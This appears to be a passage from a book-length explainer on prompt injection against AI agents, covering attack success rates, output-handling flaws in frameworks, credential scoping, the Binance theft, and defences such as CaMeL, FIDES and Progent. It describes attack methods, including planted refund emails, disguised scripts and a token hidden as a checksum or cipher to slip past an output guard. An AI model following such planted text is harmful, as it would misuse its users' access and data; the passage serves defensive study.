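| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

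The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when a stronger attacker was used on the same model weights and scenarios. A filter then stopped most of the attempts, but at least one attack still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios.

When a request appears to involve cybersecurity, Anthropic's software may pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. In the test of Fable 5.1 with the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks on Opus 5, however, worked against the model itself. A company that buys access to a strong model should therefore find out which other models may answer instead.

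Anthropic describes the coding test as a "highly permissive threat model" and keeps it as a stress test. Real attackers usually can't practise on the deployment they want to break into, and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved too. It isn't safe to assume that one model's results will hold for the next. Fable 5.1, for example, did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed attacks but worse against the older Shade.

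### How attempts add up

In Anthropic's July card, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in fifteen would succeed about 38% of the time, or 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵, but the measured figure for fifteen attempts was 20.0%.

The formula's estimate is too high because attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are easy to break and others resist every attempt, so extra attempts often target a scenario that was never going to fail. The browser test of Opus 5 shows the same pattern. If each attempt had had an independent 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios, but only 11 broke.

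A success rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts means that about 48 attacks succeeded. All of them were in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded; no attack succeeded in the others. An attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it, and the average over all scenarios is then a poor measure of the risk.

According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The same model resisted all attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a buyer needs the figure for the kind of work the product will do.

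As a rough estimate, if attempts are treated as independent, an attacker needs about 170 attempts for an even chance of one success against Opus 5 at its September rate of 0.4% for Gray Swan's fixed attacks. At 18.21%, the rate for the stronger coding attacker with the filter on, four attempts are enough. The rates come from different tests, so neither predicts what would happen at the support desk, but a shop that prepares only for the fixed attacks may face the stronger attacker.

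A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. When n independent trials produce no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the true rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that, and the rule assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Anthropic's September card reports a repeat of the browser test with 110 scenarios and attacks that testers had first developed against the older Opus 4.7. Opus 5 with safeguards again had no failures. Fable 5 had one, after its software had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

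An attacker can also target many agents at once by planting one text on a public page or sending it to a thousand inboxes. Many of the agents that read it run the same model, so they will tend to fail together. Nearly all of them may resist the text, or many may follow it before anyone has seen a first failure to learn from.

### Is a low rate good enough?

Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the drop in injection rates was the most exciting thing about Opus 5, and there is a serious argument for his enthusiasm. In the July browser test, the rate of successful injections without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. With safeguards on, an attack also has to get past both the filter and the tool-call classifier. Companies already depend on controls that sometimes fail, such as spam filters and checks for card fraud. The staff member in version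 A of the support desk was also such a control, with an error rate that nobody measured.

Attackers also face obstacles and risks that a benchmark doesn't measure. An attacker seeking a false refund from the support desk has to write from an address, refer to an order, and name a card to receive the money. Each failed email leaves a record. If the shop blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per message will probably never succeed, and would gain only the price of a lamp by succeeding. On this view, a model with a low enough rate of successful attacks is a usable boundary for ordinary business.

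An attacker can often search for a working attack in private. Anyone can buy access to the same public model, build an imitation of the shop's support desk, and test emails until one works. The shop then sees only that email. The imitation won't match the shop's real prompt exactly, so some attacks will fail, but blocking senders after three failures doesn't stop an attacker whose failed attempts were all made on the imitation.

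A good test result does not rule out a successful attack, because experiments can never prove a defence robust, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have improved a great deal since then, and his statement is too sweeping if "secure" means safe enough to trust with a small refund, but it still holds if "secure" means that a determined attacker can't get through. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

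Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides specify how much damage a successful attack would do. The optimists have the better case for small refunds, because the shop can cap and absorb the losses, and a lower success rate directly saves money. The pessimists are right about the customer database, because one successful email could expose every record in it, and blocking the sender afterwards wouldn't undo the leak. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% is worthwhile because it makes such a leak less likely, but a shop that gives the model access to all the records still depends on nobody finding text that works.

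## What the model's output can do, and with whose authority

When an attacker gets past the model's training and the filters around it, the immediate result is text. A planted email might lead the support desk's model to write a script, a database query or a refund request, but none of these does anything until another program acts on it. That program should treat the model's output like a web form filled in by a stranger, because an attacker may have determined what it contains.

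In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) trace several such attacks through web applications. They find that the flaw usually existed already in the receiving program, which handled hostile input badly, and that the model gives outsiders a new way to reach it. Many of the remedies are therefore checks that web developers already know.

### Pages and databases

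A chat window often displays the model's reply as part of a web page, so that headings and links look right. If the reply contains a script, the browser may run it with the access of whoever is logged in, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration against the DeepSeek chatbot in which a message included a disguised script for the model to decode. The page displayed the decoded script without making it safe, so the script could read the token that kept the user logged in. People gain little by doing this in their own chat window, but the attack is more dangerous if the product stores the reply, perhaps in a support ticket, and a staff member opens it later.

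The usual defence is output encoding, which replaces characters with a special meaning in a page, such as angle brackets, with codes the browser displays as ordinary characters. The staff member then sees the script as text. A product that needs some formatting can keep an allow-list of harmless elements, such as bold type and bullet points, and remove everything else. Links and images also need an allow-list of destinations, and each destination needs checking, since EchoLeak got data out through a service on Microsoft's approved list.

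A similar problem arises when a product lets people ask questions of a database in plain language and has the model write the SQL. In one experiment that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, the chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement. An outsider could ask for the contents of the users table, and the model would write the query. Instructions in the prompt against dangerous operations did not reliably prevent them.

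Parameterised queries solve this only if a developer writes the query. The shop's developer could write one that finds an order by its number, and the model would supply only the number. If the model writes the whole query, the database account's permissions have to limit what the query can do. If the account is read-only and restricted to one customer's rows, even a query for the entire table returns only those rows.

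### Interpreters and tool calls

*Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that answers maths questions by having a model write code and then running that code on its server. A visitor might word a question so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents. If the site needs only arithmetic, it can accept numbers and operators and reject everything else. If it needs operating-system commands, it can allow a short list of them and pass the arguments separately, so that the shell (the program that runs commands) never reads an argument as another command. If it has to run arbitrary code, it can't rely on a list of allowed commands, and the code should run in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.

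Some interpreters are easy to overlook, such as template engines, which fill in the blanks in a page. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed the model's reply to a template engine. The engine treated the reply as a template and ran the expressions in it as code.

A program can contain a dangerous operation and still be safe. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain the same command-running operation. The first puts text from the agent straight into the command, the second replaces that text with a fixed value, and the third checks it against an allow-list. Cui then scanned 67 public agent projects and found signs of a guard for only 12.88% of 23,866 sensitive operations. This figure may overstate the danger, because the scan found a path from an input to the operation in only 41% of cases and can miss guards. Of the 22 cases Cui reproduced,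 20 were adequately guarded under the test conditions, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was awaiting disclosure.

Tool calls usually have to match a schema, which lists the fields a call must contain and the type of each. Checking a refund request against the schema can catch a word where the amount should be, but not an order number that belongs to another customer, because that number has the right type.

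*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. One file-writing tool accepted any string as the file's location and inserted it into a command that ran with administrator rights, so a string that satisfied the schema could add its own command. The researchers scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws by getting an agent to trigger each one. They did not count tools designed to run commands, so the total does not measure how many servers deliberately let models do so.

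The software therefore needs to check whether each field's value is allowed, as well as whether its type is correct. A file location should stay inside one folder, and a refund should not exceed the price of the order. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian used five attack scenarios to test seven models in a ticket application that let the model fetch web addresses. The models differed greatly in how often they let the attacker choose the address. An allow-list of addresses would limit the damage whichever model the developer used.

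### Remote code execution in eleven frameworks

Many developers build language-model applications on frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts. A flaw in a framework can affect every product built with it. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, for remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let an outsider run code of their choice on a server.

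The software LLMSmith started from functions that run code and traced backwards through the functions that called them, until it reached one that application developers use. It found 51 such chains, and the researchers could turn 44 of them into arbitrary code execution. There were 20 separate vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an outsider to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

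Later papers often summarize this result as 19 flaws in 11 frameworks, but the researchers found none in Auto-GPT, which ran the model's code in separate containers. Other researchers had already found a way out of those containers. Three of the 20 vulnerabilities didn't depend on the model's output, so checking it would not have stopped them. An attacker could trigger them with a crafted file or a direct request to the server.

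The others arose because the frameworks ran code from the model with a weak check or none. PandasAI, a data-analysis framework, restricted the keywords and functions the code could use, but the researchers got around this with standard Python features. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex by going through a third-party library. A general-purpose language offers many ways to produce the same effect, and a list of forbidden operations has to cover all of them.

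The team then attacked 51 applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable parts. Before each attack, they checked that the application really ran code, since models sometimes invent a plausible result. In one test, they asked for the hash of a random string, a long value that a model is very unlikely to guess. They succeeded against 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. In 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server.

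The researchers chose targets they expected to be vulnerable, so their one-third success rate can't be generalized to all applications. They broke 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they had and only 3 of the 27 others. An application could also resist the attack without being well defended. Of the 34 that resisted, 13 malfunctioned, 10 couldn't run code, and only two had protection around code execution. Those two ran the model's code in the visitor's own browser, so an attacker could not use it to take over the server. This option supports fewer libraries and can be slow to load, which the researchers think is partly why it is rare.

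### What researchers have found since

Newer studies suggest that flaws of this kind are a small share of the total but unusually severe. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed them and found only 41 in which an attack has to go through a language model. The model's output ran as code in 20 of the 41 and as a database query in 7. Another 7 involved tool actions, 4 the display of output, and 3 the software that parses output. About half of the 41 were rated "critical", the highest severity level.

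In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition and examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned components related to language models. They found no new class of programming error. Code injection was the most common, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data. Of the 100 advisories they reviewed for wider design problems, 20 involved "excessive agency", meaning that the model had more autonomy or permission than was safe. GitHub advisories have no field for excessive agency, so a team that sorts its alerts by type of programming error may miss it.

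Old errors can be hard to repair in this setting. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of repair agents and models on the 41 flaws, and 16 combinations failed on every flaw in at least one category. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. When a feature works by running what the model writes, a patch that blocks the attack can easily block the feature too.

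### Whose credentials a tool call carries

Suppose a refund request has passed every check so far. It has the right fields, the order exists, and the amount matches the price. The payment system still has to determine whether the requester may have the refund, which it does by checking the credential that came with the request. That credential usually belongs to the product or the person using it, and almost never to whoever wrote the text that prompted the request.

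One common arrangement is to give the product a service account, a login for software instead of a person, that can act for every customer. Another is for the user to lend the product a token, a digital pass that lets it do what the user can do. A workplace assistant that searches an employee's files may work this way. Using the employee's token protects other employees' files, but if an outsider's email takes control of the assistant, the assistant acts with the employee's access.

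A narrower arrangement gives the agent its own identity and a short-lived token for each task. The token names the agent, the person it acts for, the permitted action and an expiry time, and the receiving system checks all of them. That system's log can then show whether an employee issued a refund or an agent issued it on the employee's behalf.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list overly broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services. An attacker can use such a token to move between systems or run up bills. MCP alone does not solve this. Sun and colleagues point out that it specifies the format of a call but does not enforce privilege boundaries, and that many tool servers have direct access to local files and the network.

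### One refund under three credentials

A customer emails the shop about a broken lamp, and text in the email leads the model to request a refund for a stranger's sofa, payable to a card the customer names. The tool call is the same in every row of this table, and only the credential differs.

| Credential | Stranger's sofa | Customer's own lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Service account that can refund anyone | The payment system pays | The payment system pays, whether or not the lamp broke |
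| Token for refunds on this customer's orders | The payment system refuses | The payment system pays, whether or not the lamp broke |
| The customer's own privileges | The payment system refuses | The shop receives a request that somebody else must approve |

With the service account, the payment system checks only whether the product may issue refunds, so it allows this one. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. With the limited token, the payment system compares the customer named in the token with the owner of the sofa order and refuses the refund because they differ, without having to evaluate the email.

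David C advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain all the access that the model's tools have. On that assumption, the amount at risk depends on the credential the tools use. Suppose the shop has 40,000 refundable orders averaging £50, and this customer has two of them. The model is equally easy to fool with either credential, but the service account puts £2 million at risk and the limited token only £100.

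The token helps only if ordinary code chooses the customer. If the model can choose, an attacker can get a token for another customer by adding one sentence to the email. The sender's address is weak evidence because people can forge it, so the shop might ask customers to log in before the product acts on their orders. The model must also have no access to the wide service account. If developers keep that account as a fallback for when the limited token fails, the product would retry the sofa request with an account that can pay it.

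### What the privilege-drop rule costs

The table's last row follows the privilege-drop rule that David C recommends, under which a model has no more authority than the people whose text it is reading. An outsider shouldn't have access to privileged tools, so a model shouldn't have access to them while reading an outsider's email.

The rule barely limits some tasks. A customer who asks where a parcel is is already allowed to look that up, so the model needs no further access to answer. The rule is more restrictive when a task depends on combining one party's text with another party's access. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to answer a supplier's email using the shop's internal price list. The supplier isn't allowed to see that list, so the assistant can't open it while the email is in its context, even though the employee is allowed to read both and write the reply.

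Read strictly, the rule leaves a model only the privileges shared by everyone whose text is in its context, so it becomes more restrictive as the number of authors grows. A model writing a weekly summary of complaints reads emails from hundreds of customers. None of them may read the others' emails, so the model would have no right to read the collection it is summarising. A public web page could restrict the model even further, because its author may have no privileges at the shop. Agents usually keep what they have read, so a page opened early in a task would restrict every later step.

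Designers can recover some usefulness by splitting the work between two models. A model with no privileges reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and one of five reasons for the refund. Ordinary code checks the form, and a second model with more access receives only the form. The attacker can still choose the order number, so the limited token remains necessary. The second model also can't judge whether the complaint is convincing, because it never sees the customer's words. Other designs attach information-flow labels to data and restrict only the actions that depend on untrusted text.

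A person can also approve an action that the rule would block. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list human approval among the defences for agents, along with least privilege (giving each component only the access its task needs) and transaction logs. For the support desk, a sensible compromise may be to let the model grant refunds up to a small amount under the limited token and to apply the strict rule above that amount. The shop then knowingly gives the model slightly more authority than the customer has, so that staff don't have to approve every small refund.

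### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to the Associated Press's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), the analysis firm TRM found that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. TRM and the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea has denied responsibility.

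Constantin (2026) summarises Binance's incident report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer, and after several interviews they sent a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets.

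Accounts differ on how much the AI tool mattered. Constantin's opening sentence says the hackers used it to take control of the wallets. The detailed sequence of events gives the tool a smaller role, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports only that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach wallet engineers' devices. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says only the attackers' use of the victim's own AI was new. Segal describes the other steps, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, as classic and says none of them required a model.

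The sequence of events supports Segal's narrower reading. The AI tool helped the attackers spread from one engineer's computer to two others, something intruders have long done without AI. The theft depended on stolen credentials and a signing service that accepted the script. The tool still mattered because the attackers had to reach the wallet developers and chose the tool to do it.

How much the tool was to blame depends partly on whose authority it used, which Constantin does not specify. If it acted with the engineer's permissions, it may have saved the attackers time without giving them any access they lacked. If it had wider permissions, it was a confused deputy, and the privilege-drop rule could have blocked that step by limiting it to the engineer's privileges. The rule would not help in the first case, because the tool cannot distinguish the engineer from an attacker working from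 the engineer's computer.

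## Enforcing limits outside the model

A narrower credential reduces what a misled model can reach. Designers can go further and have ordinary code decide whether to allow each call the model requests, regardless of what the model has read. The refund for the stranger's sofa then fails even if the email has fooled the model completely. Unlike training, such checks don't depend on the model's judgement, but with them agents complete fewer tasks and use more computing, and somebody has to write the rules.

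### Biba's rules and the reference monitor

The basic ideas come from the 1970s. In 1977, K. J. Biba described protecting important data from improper changes by giving every program and piece of data an integrity level. Under his first rule, in the version that suits agents, a program that reads data below its own level drops to that data's level. Under the second, a program may not write to anything above its current level.

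*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to models with tools. Suppose the support desk's model starts at the shop's level. When it opens a customer's email, it drops to the customer's level. A refund changes the shop's accounts, which are at the shop's level, so the model may no longer order one. Together, the two rules give an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout a run: low-integrity data may not authorise a high-integrity action. David C's privilege-drop rule is closely similar.

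Without exceptions, the invariant would make the support desk useless, because every refund starts with a customer's email. The usual exception is endorsement, in which a trusted person or piece of code checks a particular value and raises its level. The designs in this section differ mostly in how they handle endorsement.

Something also has to enforce the invariant. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor, the check that every action must pass:

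- It must run every time. If the support desk's scripts can reach the payment system with their own password, a check on the refund tool does not cover them.
- Nobody may tamper with it, so the model must not be able to edit the file that holds the refund rules.
- It must be small enough for people to verify. Forty lines of refund rules can meet this requirement, but a second language model that judges the first one's requests can't.

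### Design patterns for agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a harmful action. This principle is much like Biba's. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet it with current models, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

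| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results can do nothing; text in the request can pick a listed action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
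| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and has tools; another reads untrusted text and has none | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and readers | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has acted on it | Influence the first step, but not the later reply |

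In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model never receives the text that the reading model extracts. If the reading model extracts an address from an email, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1, and the planner can refer to it only by that name, as in "send the summary to VAR1". The software fills in the real address when it makes the call. Planted text can therefore supply a wrong address, but it can't give the planner new instructions.

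For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns. A chatbot that can only link to a customer's last order or open the password page is very hard to misuse, but it can't help someone whose lamp is broken.

### A refund under CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns and adds labels to the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design based on it, describes the parts. With the malicious sofa email, they would work like this:

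1. The shop's software gives the planning model a task that the shop wrote: find the order that the next email concerns, and refund it if the goods arrived damaged. The planner doesn't see the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the program takes the card number from the order record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It labels the text with its source (this customer) and its permitted readers (this customer and the shop's staff).
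3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined reader, a model without tools, and asks for the order number and whether the goods were damaged. The planted text misleads the reader, which returns the number of the stranger's sofa order.
4. The interpreter stores that number in a variable and keeps the label that traces it to the email. The planner never sees the number.
5. The program reaches the refund call. Before making it, the interpreter runs the shop's policy, a function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". This policy accepts an order number from an email only if the order belongs to the logged-in customer, so it returns "deny".

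The attacker also tried to have the money put on a different card, but this failed at step 1 because the program never requests a card from the reader.

For this one tool, the shop could check ownership on every refund and ignore the labels. Labels matter more when a value is acceptable from one source but not another. For example, the shop might accept bank details that a staff member typed but not ones that appeared in an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such a case, in which an agent sends a message to an address it finds in an untrusted email. Planted text can't change the message's subject or body, and the address keeps its "untrusted" label in the recipient field, where a policy can test it.

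Like the limited token, this policy restricts refunds to the customer's own orders but can't establish whether the lamp really broke.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For a support desk that handles small refunds, the extra tokens could cost more than the fraud CaMeL prevents.

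A company also has to rebuild its agent around the interpreter, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyse where information flows. It recommends a smaller language designed for security, which would help with Anderson's third requirement.

### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

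CaMeL's planner writes its program before the email is read, which suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft for agents that choose each step based on the previous result (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

FIDES gives data an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Suppose an assistant drafts a reply from a price list that only staff may read and an email that staff and a supplier may read. Only staff may read the draft, and it counts as untrusted because part of it came from outside.

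Two policies then apply to tool calls. The assistant may take a consequential action only if untrusted data played no part in it, and may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy, which protects confidentiality, is less restrictive than the strict privilege-drop rule because the assistant may read both texts and is checked when it tries to send the reply. If the reply legitimately includes a price, someone still has to approve its release.

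Labels can quickly stop an ordinary agent from acting, because one untrusted tool result makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing such results in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but only when they would change the conversation's label. If the planner needs information from the contents, it can query an isolated model, with software restricting the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Planted text can still change the answer from no to yes, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry new instructions. A policy can therefore accept one from an untrusted email where it would refuse free text. In the lamp example, the shop would accept only "damaged: yes" from the customer.

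Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the fixed-form answers. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
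|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies block little and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, raised the travel figure to 68%. Current models would probably do better, but some losses are intended. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent.

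The researchers also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so FIDES had correct labels from the start. A company that installs it would have to work out its own labels.

### Progent: rules about tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a checker between it and its tools. The checker enforces a policy, which is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule for the support desk might allow refunds of up to £60 on two listed orders.

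A fixed list of permitted actions can't cover a task whose steps emerge along the way. In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in Alice's email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to expand to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following it would also require expanding the policy.

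A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates to it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text might persuade this model too, so its updates may loosen the limits. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval from a person or from a setting that either accepts or rejects every such update.

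On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing task completion. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures come from a setting that approves every policy change, to imitate a careless user. They measure how well a model writes policies, since nothing stopped a policy from expanding. When a person reviewed every policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was light.

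In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reproduced the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. With Progent, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent, because the small model ignored the planted instructions. In the other two settings, the average fell from about 39% to about 6%.

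The drawbacks were much greater than in the original test. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, so a company that uses one to save money may lose the savings to failed tasks.

### Keeping secrets, strangers' text and exits apart

Some leaks can be prevented with a simpler rule. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) identifies three things that together let an attacker steal data through planted text: a secret in the context, untrusted content, and a way to act on the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. In EchoLeak, the three were company files, an outsider's email, and answers that could load images from the web.

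A team can apply this rule to a data-flow diagram before writing code. At the support desk, the team could block the model that reads an email from accessing other customers' records, or from choosing where a message goes. But the rule covers only leaks. It doesn't cover a fraudulent refund, which requires a stranger's text and a payment tool but no confidential data.

Rahman and Kim tested ways to remove one of the conditions an attack needs. Their agent summarised web pages while holding a fake session token that it was supposed to send only to one trusted address. GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack every time. When the page presented the token as a routine technical field, such as part of a checksum, some wordings succeeded in all 20 trials.

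Two defences reduced the success of these reworded attacks to zero. The first was a destination allow-list, which blocks every message to an unlisted address, whatever the message contains. The second was a planner/reader split, in which the model that reads the page never has the token and the model that makes tool calls never sees the page. The split preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness on ten harmless pages. A guard that searched outgoing messages for the token did worse. It caught every encoding its designers had anticipated, but missed every message in which the model wrote the token in a simple cipher that it wasn't built to detect.

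The two zeros are not very surprising, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge, because a reader that doesn't have the token can't leak it. The experiment was also an easy case for both defences because the agent made a single decision, the summary never needed the token, and there was only one legitimate destination. A long allow-list is harder to maintain, and a listed service may pass data on, as in EchoLeak.

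### Why the same ideas failed at the command line

In October 2026, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *INFUSE*. Their benchmark has 40 software tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up servers, and 56 attacks planted in files, settings and program output. The agent acts only by typing shell commands, one per turn, and has no separate tools for email or payments.

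The researchers adapted two of the designs to this setting. Their version of Progent breaks each command into its parts and allows only the parts the task requires. Their "CaMeL-style" defence derives a fixed policy from the user's request and blocks commands that would send data anywhere the policy doesn't allow. The percentages are attack success rates over about 200 combinations of task and attack.

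| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The only clear change is that Claude Sonnet 4.6's results got worse under Progent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 54.0% to 17.0%.

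The type of action probably explains much of the contrast with AgentDojo. A call to a refund tool has separate fields for the order, amount and card, and a rule can check each one. Shell commands can achieve the same effect in many ways, and a hostile command often looks the same as a harmless one. One INFUSE attack makes the agent install a common Python library in an old version with known flaws. If the real task is to set up the project's libraries, a policy that permits the task has to permit changes to the same file.

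The adaptations also left out important parts. The CaMeL-style defence has no quarantined reader, so the model that chooses the commands also reads the planted text. Rahman and Kim's split kept the quarantined reader but left out most of CaMeL's labels, and it withstood the attacks.

Scoring may account for some of the rest. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model judge each run and told it to count the agent as compromised if its reasoning showed that it had adopted the attacker's goal. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the monitor blocked the agent's attempt to steal a key. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo similarly counted some blocked calls as successes, and they corrected for this by hand. For these two defences, Nguyen and colleagues give only the judge's figures, so it's unclear how many of the attacks did any damage.

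None of this explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so much worse with Progent. In the main benchmark, spending limits cut many of its runs short, which made its attack rate look low. The 6.5% here may look low for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent.

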